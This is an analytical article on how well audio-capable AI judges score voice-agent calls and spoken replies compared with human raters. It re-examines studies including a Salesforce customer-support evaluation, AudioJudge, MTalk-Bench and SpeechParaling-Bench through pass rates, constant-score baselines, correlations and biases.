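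Whether a text judge can notice such an error depends on where its text comes from. Gosai and colleagues used the text that a model produces alongside its speech, which shows what the model was supposed to say but not any mistakes in the voice. They call the lack of raw audio evaluation a key limitation. Models that could reply in either text or speech passed an average of 19.4% of conversations when replying in text and 16.8% when replying in speech. The judge read text in both cases, so the drop reflects worse wording and doesn't include any mistakes in the voice.

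The alternative is to transcribe the recording with a speech recogniser. If the voice clearly says "six fifty", the transcript will probably contain the wrong time and the judge can catch it. But the recogniser can also hide a mispronounced name or add a mistake of its own.

Akkiraju and colleagues show that a speech recogniser's mistakes can lower a model's score, although they studied spoken questions rather than spoken answers. In one case, the recogniser got the Telugu word for ringworm wrong and turned "What causes ringworm?" into "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Although the recogniser's word error rate was about 30%, Gemini's score stayed the same on 83% of questions, fell on 12% and rose on 5%.

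Names and numbers are especially risky because a wrong one often still makes sense. A judge that reads "Your flight leaves at 6:50" cannot detect a wrong time unless it also has the correct one. Developers can compare the model's generated text with a transcript of its speech and look for names and numbers that differ. A difference means there is a mistake in either the speech or the transcript, and someone has to listen to the recording to find out which.

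## What happened when AI judges and three people scored the same voice-agent calls?

An AI judge has to hear a call to catch a misspoken flight time. In July 2026, Sayyad and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests of a judge that listens to the audio. Three trained people and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same 209 recordings of a Salesforce customer-support agent from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers concluded that the judge could replace a human rater, or join the panel as a fourth, on the qualities where the evidence supports it.

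The paper's tables weaken the case for replacing human raters with Gemini. Across the eight qualities, Gemini's scores came within 1 point of the human mean 70% of the time, while giving every call a 5 would have done so 75% of the time.

### The recordings and the eight qualities

Of the 209 recordings, 152 were ordinary conversations between the agent and simulated callers. The callers had American, British, Indian, French or Italian accents. Some whispered, spoke very fast or kept interrupting. The team compressed the sound in 69 of these calls with a codec, as phone networks do.

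The other 57 recordings were deliberately damaged copies of ten good ones. The team made six copies of each, with a different fault in every copy, but three copies failed to render. The raters didn't know which recordings were damaged.

Most of the eight qualities are what their names suggest, but four need explaining:

- Accent handling is whether the conversation flows naturally whatever the caller's accent.
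- Speaking-rate adaptation is whether the agent matches the caller's pace.
- Interruption quality is whether the sound stays free of pops and clicks when both parties talk at once.
- Overall fidelity combines the pronunciation of names and numbers with clarity, prosody and sound quality. The judge could only answer low, medium or high here, which the team converted to 1, 3 and 5, while the raters used the whole scale.

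The judge received each recording twice, once with a prompt for four of the qualities and once with a prompt for the rest. The file kept the agent and the caller on separate channels, but the judge may have heard them mixed together. According to *Audio understanding*, a page in Google's Gemini API documentation, Gemini merges a recording's channels into one. If Gemini also does this on Google Cloud, which the team used, the judge had to tell the agent from the caller by voice and context. In *call transcription with Gemini*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer tfriedel reported that this merging caused Gemini to mix up the speakers when transcribing two-channel calls.

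### How closely the scores agreed

This table gives the main results, starting with the quality that people scored highest. Both correlation columns are averages over single raters, so they can be compared with each other. The pass rate compares the judge with the mean of all three raters.

| Quality | Human mean | Judge within 1 point | Rank correlation, person with person | Rank correlation, judge with person |
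|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 4.88 | 92.3% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 4.71 | 66.5% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 90.9% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Overall fidelity | 4.38 | 43.5% | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 89.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Speaking-rate adaptation | 4.03 | 48.8% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Natural prosody | 3.94 | 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Interruption quality | 3.20 | 60.3% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

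Sayyad and colleagues base their case for a fourth rater partly on the pass rates, which were between 60% and 92% on six of the eight qualities. They also compare the judge's correlation with people to people's correlation with each other. The two correlations were within 0.07 of each other on five qualities, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped on seven. Their final evidence is a test with the damaged recordings.

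The researchers say they chose the threshold of 0.07 after seeing the data. It falls in a gap between the fifth-closest quality, at 0.07, and the sixth, at 0.12. A threshold of 0.05 would have left three qualities instead of five, but the late choice did little harm because 0.10, the usual limit in automated test scoring, would have given the same five. A bigger problem is that almost all the correlations are close to zero, for people as well as for the judge.

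### Why high pass rates came with low correlations

Part of the reason is a ceiling effect, an extreme case of the restriction of range described earlier. On accent handling, at least half of the calls had a human mean of exactly 5, so the raters had almost no differences to rank.

The same pattern appears in other fields. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of scores for the form of summaries were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than 1 point apart, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11. Weighted kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 for a count in the same paper that varied widely from case to case.

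For speech clarity, the judge was within 1 point of the human mean on 90.9% of calls, yet the reported Krippendorff's α is −0.15, which is worse than chance. Another ceiling effect doesn't seem to fully explain this, because scores crowded near the top of the scale would normally bring α close to zero, and −0.15 is some way below that.

The average scores suggest that the practice calls and the meeting beforehand had not made the raters equally strict. One rater gave speech clarity an average of 3.74, while the other two averaged 4.71 and 4.85. All three scores were within 1 point of each other on only 50.7% of calls. The raters may also have been listening for different things. If three raters with those averages had no shared opinion about which calls were clearer, and each one's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75, their α would be about −0.15.

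The judge could still pass, because it only had to be near the raters' average score. If three raters give a call 3, 5 and 5, the average is 4.33, so a judge's score of either 4 or 5 is within 1 point of it.

A near-zero α can therefore mean that the calls were too similar to rank or that the raters couldn't rank them. The same ambiguity arose in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, a study of a form for rating hospital documents. For language and clarity, α was 0.02, but Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and so stays high when most scores are the same, was 0.88. The study attributes part of the difference to scores clustering at the top of the scale, but adds that the raters may have been unable to tell good documents from better ones, or that the score descriptions may have been too vague.

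Sayyad and colleagues attribute the raters' disagreement on two qualities, overall fidelity and speaking-rate adaptation, to the rubric, because the raters interpreted its descriptions differently. The median of the human mean scores was 4.33 for the first and 4.00 for the second, which left some room for disagreement. They recommend leaving both qualities out of headline results until the rubric is rewritten. Speech clarity may need to be left out too, since the raters' scores were within 1 point of each other less often on clarity (50.7%) than on overall fidelity (62.2%).

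None of this happens when good and bad results are both common. In the study of group conversations by Xiong and colleagues, the judge passed 60.2% of checklist items and people passed 61.9%. The choice of agreement measure hardly mattered there, since Cohen's kappa was 0.63 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.67. AC1 is a relative of AC2 for pass/fail decisions.

### A judge that always says 5

How impressive a pass rate is depends on how often a constant score would also pass. The Salesforce team didn't report that comparison, but it can be calculated from their table that sorts the calls by mean human score. A judge that always gives a 5 is within 1 point of the human mean exactly when that mean is 4 or higher. The figures below for that judge are calculated from the published counts.

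| Quality | Calls with a human mean of 4 or higher | Always 5, within 1 point | Gemini 2.5 Flash, within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 203 | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 191 | 91.4% | 66.5% |
| Speech clarity | 185 | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Audio clarity | 182 | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Overall fidelity | 176 | 84.2% | 43.5% |
| Speaking-rate adaptation | 139 | 66.5% | 48.8% |
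| Natural prosody | 125 | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| Interruption quality | 56 | 26.8% | 60.3% |

The constant judge does better than Gemini on four qualities, including names and numbers, where it leads by 25 points. Gemini leads by only five calls on speech clarity and four on audio clarity. Its only large lead is on interruption quality, where people used more of the scale.

Sayyad and colleagues treat a pass rate of 60% as the minimum for a usable judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the constant judge each reached it on six qualities. The constant judge missed it by one call on a seventh, prosody.

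A judge that always gives a 4 would do even better than one that always gives a 5, because it would pass all the same calls plus those with a human mean from 3 up to 4. Its exact pass rate isn't available because the published table puts human means from 2.5 up to 4 in one group. But the only average of three whole-number scores between 2.5 and 3 is 2.67, so the judge would fail only the calls in that group with that mean. It would beat Gemini on speech clarity if at least 6 of the 24 calls in the group had a mean of at least 3, and on prosody if at least 17 of 82 did. Both are very likely. Interruption quality is probably the only measure on which Gemini could still score higher.

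The 152 ordinary calls fall into 13 groups by accent and caller behaviour. In four of those groups, Gemini gave every call the same score for accent handling, as a constant judge would, and was within 1 point of the human mean every time.

### What equal correlations can show

On accent handling, the correlations don't answer this objection. A judge that gave every call the same score would have no correlation with anyone, but Gemini's correlation with people was just 0.04, and people's correlation with each other was 0.08. Swapping one rater for Gemini would therefore hardly change how much the panel agreed about the ranking. This doesn't mean Gemini ranks the calls well, because there is little sign that the raters did.

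A judge that assigned scores at random would have a true correlation of zero with every rater. Going by the width of the study's intervals, its confidence interval with 209 calls would run from roughly −0.14 to 0.14. That interval would overlap the human one on six of the eight qualities, and Gemini's overlapped on seven, so overlap barely distinguishes Gemini from a random judge.

The stricter test, a gap of at most 0.07, is harder to pass by luck. A random judge would pass it on about two of the eight qualities on average. Gemini passed on five, so it probably picked up something the raters also noticed, but very little, because the correlations on those five qualities were only 0.04 to 0.13.

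Low correlations between raters also make the reference scores less trustworthy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.08 between single raters gives the mean of three a reliability of about 0.21. For speech clarity it is 0.03, so differences between calls in the mean human score are almost entirely noise. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but small errors wouldn't make a value that low acceptable. Sayyad and colleagues acknowledge that three raters are few and that a larger panel would be the best check of their conclusions.

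The comparison is most informative for interruption quality and audio clarity, because people agreed most on these two. Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly worse than a person on both. Its correlation with raters was 0.11 on interruption quality, compared with 0.25 between raters, and 0.25 on audio clarity, compared with 0.47 between raters. Correlation with the true audio-clarity scores, free of rater noise, would be about 0.36 for Gemini and about 0.69 for a single rater.

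### Why people agreed on audio clarity

Even the human agreement on audio clarity came mostly from the damaged recordings. When Sayyad and colleagues left those out, the correlation between raters fell from 0.47 to 0.07.

Restriction of range also explains this. Most of the ordinary calls sounded fine, and the raters didn't agree about which sounded slightly better, though they agreed that some of the damaged ones sounded bad. Only 27 recordings had a mean human score below 4 for audio clarity. About as many copies had the three faults that people noticed most, and these are probably largely the same recordings.

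If two raters agree that 27 of 209 recordings are worse than the rest, but their rankings are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is still about 0.34. It is higher if many of the good recordings are tied at 5.

The judge's agreement with the human raters also came from the damaged recordings. Among those 57 recordings, its rank correlation with the human mean was 0.56. In the groups of ordinary calls, most of which had about ten recordings, the correlation ranged from −0.54 to 0.51, as one would expect from chance.

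The relevant correlation depends on what the judge will be used for. A team that wants to detect broken audio should test the judge on recordings with broken audio, where the relevant human correlation is 0.47. If a team is comparing two versions of an agent that both sound clean, this study provides no evidence that three people could rank them on audio clarity, let alone that the judge could.

### The damaged recordings

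The damaged recordings allow a test that doesn't depend on raters agreeing about small differences, since everyone knows which copy has the fault. Sayyad and colleagues counted a fault as caught if the score fell by at least 1 point from the score of the undamaged original. They used the eight originals for which all three raters had scored both versions. These are the results for audio clarity:

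| Fault | What the team changed | Caught by people | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Added hiss louder than the agent's voice | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Clipping | Cut off the loudest peaks of the agent's voice | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Lower sample rate | Removed high frequencies and added distortion | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Silence | Inserted a gap of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
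| Missing speech | Removed 0.15 to 0.4 seconds | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Wrong vowel | Replaced 0.1 to 0.3 seconds with another vowel | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The AI judge detected heavy noise as reliably as people did, which a judge that gave every call the same score could not do. It did not detect clipping at all, although every clipped copy sounded clearly worse to people.

The way Gemini processes sound may be part of the reason. Google says Gemini reduces audio to 16 Kbps and merges the channels, and either step could blur the distortion in the agent's voice. According to Google Cloud's *Audio understanding (speech only)*, the models may also make mistakes recognising non-speech sounds. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini missed the distortion for these reasons or detected it and treated it as unimportant.

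People and the AI judge both missed most of the short gaps and altered vowels. The wrong vowel should have affected the score for names and numbers most, but people and the judge each caught it there only one time in eight. The swapped vowel lasted a fraction of a second, and the method didn't require it to fall in a name. Equal results on such a faint fault are weak evidence of whether the judge could replace a person.

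Sayyad and colleagues compared the judge with people on 48 combinations of six faults and eight qualities, and report that the judge was at least as sensitive on 45 of them. In 41 of those 45, the test found no difference either way. They warn that with only seven or eight recordings, the test could have missed a large difference, and that two or three of the seven differences they did find could be false alarms.

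People and the judge scored the same recordings, so a paired test suits the data better. Only two of the 48 differences remain significant under that test, and people did better in both. One is for the effect of clipping on audio clarity scores. The other is for the effect of noise on scores for pronouncing names and numbers, where people lowered their score for all eight noisy copies and the judge for none. The rubric supports the lower scores because it gives the lowest score to names that a listener can't make out. One could still side with the judge because the agent's pronunciation was the same in both versions, but a caller needs to be able to hear an order number, however well the agent pronounced it.

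Greater sensitivity also isn't always an advantage. The judge lowered its score for accent handling on five of the eight noisy copies, while people did so on none. The team added the noise after the call, so the agent's handling of the caller's accent was unchanged. On the clipped copies, the judge didn't lower its score for audio clarity but lowered its score for prosody half the time. It may have detected the distortion and scored it under the wrong heading, or its scores may vary by a point between runs. Scoring the undamaged originals twice would help to distinguish these explanations.

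The team suggests sending a call to human raters whenever the judge scores its audio clarity below 4. That rule would miss clipping, which doesn't lower the judge's score, so the team also proposes a simple program that looks for flattened peaks in the signal and needs no AI model.

### Changing the judge model

Sayyad and colleagues then scored all 209 recordings again with two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without changing the prompts. For these two models they published the signed bias as well:

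| Quality | 3.5 Flash, within 1 point | 3.5 Flash, bias | 3.1 Pro, within 1 point | 3.1 Pro, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 95.7% | −0.35 | 76.6% | −0.80 |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 81.8% | −0.14 | 61.2% | −0.80 |
| Speech clarity | 94.3% | +0.30 | 86.1% | +0.25 |
| Overall fidelity | 74.2% | −0.02 | 52.6% | −0.85 |
| Audio clarity | 82.3% | −0.20 | 34.9% | −1.52 |
| Speaking-rate adaptation | 69.4% | −0.75 | 37.3% | −1.44 |
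| Natural prosody | 92.3% | −0.08 | 67.0% | −0.55 |
| Interruption quality | 70.3% | +0.55 | 71.8% | +0.15 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the 60% mark on all eight qualities. Its average pass rate was 83%, compared with 75% for the judge that always gives a 5, but the always-5 judge had a higher pass rate on four qualities, including accent handling and names and numbers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60% on only five qualities, mainly because it was much stricter. Its average score for audio clarity was 2.81, while the strictest of the three people averaged 3.66. A team that sent every call scored below 4 to human raters would have far more calls to review using this model, even if the agent hadn't changed. This strictness did not show in the model's rank correlations, which were about as high as those of the other two models.

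The study's best evidence for using an AI judge comes from the newer models' scores for interruption quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash correlated with single raters at 0.40 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.41, compared with 0.25 between raters. The raters used much of the scale, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the gap. They still differed greatly in strictness, with average scores of 2.24, 3.43 and 3.92, so even when they ranked calls similarly, they disagreed about what score the calls deserved.

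The researchers' own summary obscures this result because it counts only the qualities on which the two correlations differ by at most 0.07 in either direction. A judge therefore fails on a quality if it agrees with people much better than they agree with each other. By this count, Gemini 3.5 Flash passes on 4 of 8 qualities and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 5. If a judge fails only when its correlation with people is the lower of the two by more than 0.07, both of these newer models pass on seven qualities, all but audio clarity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passes on five.

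Sayyad and colleagues advise rechecking the pass rate on a small sample before changing the model, but developers don't always control when the model changes. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The Salesforce team tested neither replacement, so a developer who validated one of the original judges in the summer and hasn't changed the code since may now be using a judge that nobody has compared with human raters.

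The change is easier to notice on the platform the Salesforce team used, because a request for a retired model there typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. In May 2026, that page listed October 16 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about three months after the study came out.

### How much the judge saves

Sayyad and colleagues estimate that human rating costs roughly a hundred times as much as the judge, though they call this a directional internal estimate. The judge's cost is easy to check. Google counts 32 tokens, its billing units, for each second of audio, so a 5-minute call is 9,600 tokens, or 19,200 with two prompts, and a weekly batch of 100 calls is 1.92 million. At $1.50 per million input tokens, which Releasebot lists as the price of the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the audio would cost about $2.90. The written prompts and the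 judge's answers add to that, but their figure of "a few dollars" is about right.

The human side of the comparison is less convincing. The researchers say the hundredfold gap holds even if people still score the two disputed qualities on every call and spot-check 10% of the rest. But a rater spends 6 to 8 minutes on a 5-minute call, mostly listening to it. Scoring only two qualities would still take at least 5 minutes per call at normal speed, so three raters would need at least 25 hours in total for 100 calls, compared with 35 hours for all eight qualities.

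Dropping the two disputed qualities, as the team recommends elsewhere, saves much more time. Three raters who check 10 of the 100 calls need about 3.5 hours, a tenth of the original time. A hundredfold saving would require cutting almost all the human checks.

The team also expects to go from 100 calls a week to 1,000 without hiring more raters. This estimate is easier to defend, because checking a tenth of the 1,000 calls would take three people the same 35 hours they now spend on 100.

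## Can a judge rank systems well while scoring single answers badly?

In the Salesforce study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores did little to predict which calls people had rated higher. But many developers only want to know which of two systems gives better answers overall, so they compare averages over hundreds of answers. Researchers call agreement on single answers "item-level" and agreement on the averages or ranking of whole systems "system-level". A judge can do badly at the item level and still do well at the system level, but only if its errors don't favor some systems over others.

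### What averaging removes

Part of a judge's error varies at random from one answer to the next, and averaging shrinks it. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on single answers, it has one of 0.15 points on the average of 100 answers and 0.05 on the average of 900. Leniency doesn't shrink, because it pushes every score the same way. When a judge compares system A with system B, its errors combine as follows:

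Reported gap = true gap + (leniency to A − leniency to B) + random error

Suppose system A deserves an average of 3.6 and system B deserves 3.4. A judge that scores both 0.8 points too high gives them 4.4 and 4.2. The gap and the order are still correct because the error is the same for both systems. If the judge adds another 0.3 points to B's score, perhaps because it is biased toward B's voice, it gives them 4.4 and 4.5 and ranks B first.

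Scoring more answers makes this worse. The table shows how often each judge would put A first if the random error in the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points per question:

| Questions | Judge equally lenient to both | Judge 0.3 points more lenient to B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 37% |
| 100 | 91% | 25% |
| 900 | over 99% | 2% |

The same reasoning explains how a judge can have a weak item-level correlation but a strong system-level one. Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge's random error on each answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The judge's averages then correlate with the true ones at 0.32 if it scores one answer per system and at 0.96 if it scores 100. But if the judge's leniency also varies between systems, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and no relation to their quality, the correlation can't rise above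 0.86 however many answers it scores.

Leniency that rises steadily as quality falls does less harm to the ranking. It narrows the score gaps between systems but doesn't reverse their order unless it rises by more than quality falls.

### Weak on single clips, strong on rankings

*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested audio judges on both ranking systems and judging single answers. The paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its judges make pairwise comparisons and can declare a tie between full replies.

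The item-level tests used pairs of short clips. For pronunciation, GPT-4o-Audio had to decide whether two recordings of a word matched. For speaking rate, it had to say which of two clips by the same speaker was faster. With a basic prompt, it was right 46.0% and 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two people who did the same tests were right 69.5% and 77.8% of the time.

In the basic set-up, the model received the two clips as separate files with text in between. Joining them into one recording raised accuracy to 66.0% on pronunciation, close to the human figure, but only to 54.2% on speaking rate. Adding four solved examples, also joined into one recording, barely changed either result. The researchers suggest that a model compares sounds more easily when it doesn't have to switch between audio and text. Each test had about 200 pairs, so these percentages could be off by about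 7 points either way.

To compare whole systems, the team built SpeakBench, a set of 82 spoken instructions that call for a particular delivery, such as a countdown from 10 to 1 that starts slowly and speeds up. Thirteen systems answered them, and four people made 508 comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of systems. Three specialised AI judges, all the same model with different prompts, decided by majority vote. One considered only the words, one only the tone and expressiveness, and one only the clarity and naturalness of the speech.

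With Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three roles, the ranking of the 13 systems had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for a single Gemini judge. For GPT-4o-Audio, three judges raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.80.

The published win rates show where the 0.91 comes from. Gemini and the human raters put the same two systems at the top, the same five in the middle and the same six at the bottom. Among the middle five, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. Shuffling the systems at random within these three groups would still give an overall correlation of about 0.85 on average. (The groups are drawn here with the results in view, which flatters them a little.)

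There were too few human comparisons to establish the right order of the middle five systems, however. Each system took part in about 78, so its win rate has a standard error of around 6 percentage points, and the win rates of these five ranged only from 56% to 67%. SpeakBench therefore shows that the judge can tell strong systems from weak ones, but not that it can tell which of two similar versions is better, as a developer comparing them would need.

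A larger test in the same paper shows the effect of averaging more directly. The team took written chatbot conversations that people had already voted on and had synthetic voices read them aloud. Over 7,800 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict as people 56.1% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three options, but its ranking of the chatbots correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. GPT-4o-Audio's results were almost identical. On a random sample of 1,000 of these pairs, the correlations were only 0.81 for Gemini and 0.90 for GPT-4o-Audio, probably mostly because there were fewer comparisons. The test covered only the content of the replies, since the original voters had read them.

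### Comparing two clips or scoring one

In an appendix, Manakul and colleagues compared pairwise judging with single scores on three collections of speech clips that people had rated for quality. For the single scores, the judge rated each clip from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the higher-scoring clip in each pair as the judge's choice and gave half credit for ties.

| Collection | Single scores | Single scores with four joined examples | Direct comparison |
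|---|---|---|---|
| English, naturalness | 52.8% | 55.3% | 70.5% |
| Mandarin with added noise, quality | 46.5% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| Thai, pronunciation | 51.5% | 53.5% | 65.5% |

The English result is especially poor because the human ratings of the two clips always differed by more than a point. Without examples, the mean squared error of the single scores was between 3.2 and 3.4. If the human ratings were spread evenly between 1 and 5, a judge that gave every clip a 3 would have a mean squared error of only 1.3. Being equally lenient on every clip could raise a judge's squared error, but it couldn't reduce its choices between two clips to chance.

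In these results, comparisons worked better than single scores when this judge rated sound quality. Chiang and colleagues got useful single scores for speaking style from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the advantage of comparisons may not hold for every model and task. Single scores also avoid position bias, the tendency to favour a clip because of its place in the pair.

### Position and length

To measure position bias, Manakul and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same position twice. On the content of spoken chatbot replies, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash both favoured the first reply, but their verdicts didn't depend on position in 89.8% and 87.4% of pairs respectively. The bias was far larger on speaking rate. In 49.2% of pairs, GPT-4o-Audio called the second clip faster in both orders. In those pairs it was right in one order and wrong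 in the other, which helps to explain its near-chance accuracy. On naturalness, the bias grew as the human ratings of the two clips got closer.

Position bias does limited damage to a ranking if each system appears equally often in each position, because the bias then acts like random error and averages out. It still wastes comparisons, especially between similar systems, which take the most comparisons to rank.

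Length bias is harder to deal with. In pairs that people had rated as ties, all the judges in *AudioJudge* tended to prefer the longer reply. A system that gives long answers usually gives them to every question, so this preference consistently favours that system, and swapping the order of the replies doesn't remove it. *AudioJudge* argues that its ranking was unaffected because ties made up only about 20% of the data and length didn't favour particular models. A team comparing a talkative system with a terse one can't assume the same of its own ranking.

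People prefer longer answers too. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had human raters and three AI judges compare replies from spoken conversations of several turns. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often each chose the longer or the first-placed reply and how often it chose the other:

| Evaluator | Preference for the longer reply | Preference for the first reply |
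|---|---|---|
| People | +12.9 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | +14.2 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | +17.3 | −3.0 |

Only Gemini's position effect was statistically significant. The paper describes the judges' length bias as substantially greater than people's, but Gemini's was less than a third of the human figure, and the other two judges' confidence intervals overlap with people's. Some of the preference for longer replies may also be justified, since a very short reply can leave out something the user needed. Unlike *AudioJudge*, this analysis wasn't limited to replies that people considered equally good.

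Length affects Gemini's judgments relatively little, so Gemini would rank long-winded systems lower than people do. This is a flaw if the goal is to predict human votes, but human votes are the wrong target if the goal is to reward concise answers.

### A reversal in practice

*MTalk-Bench* also contains a real case of the reversal in the worked example. People and AI judges scored ten spoken-language models and a set of recorded human replies against checklists of yes-or-no criteria. This table shows the percentage of criteria met for five of the models, with each judge's bias in brackets:

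| Model being judged | People | GPT-4o Realtime as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 77.4 | 77.3 (−0.1) | 69.5 (−7.9) |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 71.8 | 67.3 (−4.5) | 52.9 (−18.9) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 55.7 | 66.8 (+11.0) | 50.1 (−5.6) |
| Kimi-Audio | 55.2 | 70.7 (+15.5) | 58.2 (+3.0) |
| AnyGPT | 32.8 | 55.1 (+22.3) | 11.4 (−21.3) |

Human raters scored Qwen-Omni-Turbo almost 17 points above Kimi-Audio, but the AI judges scored it lower, GPT-4o Realtime by 3 points and Gemini by 5. Chance is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because each model had about 145 human assessments and each judge scored 270 samples per model. Even if single scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 20-point difference between the human and GPT-4o Realtime gaps would have a standard error of only about 4 points.

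GPT-4o Realtime's reversal came mostly from its scores for tone and other vocal cues. On those criteria, people gave Qwen-Omni-Turbo 78.8 and Kimi-Audio 50.1, while the judge gave them 66.3 and 75.6. It scored the two models almost equally on meaning. Both judges also ranked Kimi-Audio higher when they compared replies in pairs, so changing the format didn't fix the reversal. GPT-4o-audio's uneven leniency in Chiang and colleagues' role-plays was an earlier sign of the same weakness.

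A rank correlation can be high despite an error this large. The correlation with the human ranking, calculated from the published averages of all 11 entries, is 0.76 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.83 for Gemini. Du and colleagues conclude that scores and comparisons separate systems reliably only when the gaps are large. Kimi-Audio's case suggests that even a gap of 17 points out of 100 may be too small.

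The team got better results by giving the judges transcripts with tags for laughter, background sounds and similar cues. On non-verbal qualities, the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was sometimes near zero when the judges worked from audio, but often above 0.85 when they read the tagged text. A person or another system still has to listen to the audio and add the tags before the judge can use them.

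### Perfect agreement on five systems

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest system-level correlations. Gemini 3 Pro compared spoken replies from four systems with those of a fixed fifth system, in random order. The tasks included speaking in a sarcastic tone and moving from a whisper to normal volume. People also judged a sample of 416 pairs. The rank correlation between Gemini's verdicts and theirs was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English.

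Each figure comes from only five systems. A correlation of 0.90 means that the judge and the human raters swapped two neighbouring systems and agreed on the rest. Of the 120 possible orders of five systems, 5 give a correlation of at least 0.90, so a judge ranking at random would do this well about 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues call both results statistically significant, but an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.083 for the Chinese result.

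The systems were also easy to separate. In English, the judge's overall scores were 65, 49, 31, 16 and 14 out of 100. Only the last two were close, and swapping them would have lowered the correlation from a perfect 1.00 to 0.90. The paper doesn't report how often the judge and people chose the same winner in individual pairs.

### Speech judges that disagree with one another

A test with more systems gave a weaker result for speech. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced Omni-StoryBench, in which AI systems continue a children's story with a picture, a passage of narration and a spoken line for a character. They tested 32 configurations on 900 pairs of story pages and used three AI judges for each kind of output. The judges' average scores for the configurations had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.86 for text, 0.88 for images and 0.72 for speech.

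The human scores covered only 10 of the 900 page pairs. When the researchers restricted the AI scores to those 10, the correlation for speech fell to 0.55. Some of the weakness comes from the human ratings. Each configuration had fewer than five speech ratings on average, 73% of the scores were a 7 or an 8 out of 10, and agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's α of 0.26 to 0.35).

Comparing the judges with one another avoids these problems, because all three scored nearly every answer. The next table gives their agreement on speech, on a scale from 1 to 10:

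| Pair of speech judges | Rank correlation, single answers | Rank correlation, 32 configurations | Average gap on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next and MOSS-Audio | 0.35 | 0.73 | 3.0 points |
| Audio Flamingo Next and Kimi-Audio | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.1 points |
| MOSS-Audio and Kimi-Audio | 0.27 | 0.60 | 2.9 points |

Averaging improved agreement between every pair of judges. It also removed most of the harm from large differences in overall leniency. Audio Flamingo Next gave an average score of 8.3 and Kimi-Audio 4.7, which doesn't affect the ranking. But with almost 900 answers per configuration, the averages contain very little random error. The correlation of 0.40 must therefore be low mainly because the two judges treat particular configurations differently, and more answers wouldn't raise it. The text judges correlated with one another at 0.87 or more on single answers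 and at 0.97 or more on configurations.

Judges that read text can also agree well with people on single answers. In *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests Chinese voice assistants, GPT-4o scored written versions of the replies, and its scores had a correlation above 0.77 with human averages. But some of the five models in that check scored too close together for the researchers to be sure of their order.

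### How uncertain the correlations are

The precision of a system-level correlation depends on the number of systems, not the number of answers, because each system contributes just one point. The approximate intervals below use Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal, with a standard error of √(1.06/(n − 3)) for n systems.

| Test | Systems | Rank correlation with people | Approximate 95% interval |
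|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, three Gemini judges | 13 | 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| *MTalk-Bench* checklists, GPT-4o Realtime | 11 | 0.76 | 0.28 to 0.94 |
| *MTalk-Bench* checklists, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| *SpeechParaling-Bench*, Chinese | 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| *SpeechParaling-Bench*, English | 5 | 1.00 | formula doesn't apply |
| Omni-StoryBench, speech | 32 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.86 |

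The differences between these correlations are well within the uncertainty, so the table can't show which judge is best. The improvement from 0.85 to 0.91 with the three specialised judges on SpeakBench is also well within the uncertainty. Even the interval for Omni-StoryBench is probably too narrow, because many of its 32 configurations share a text model or a voice synthesiser and so aren't independent.

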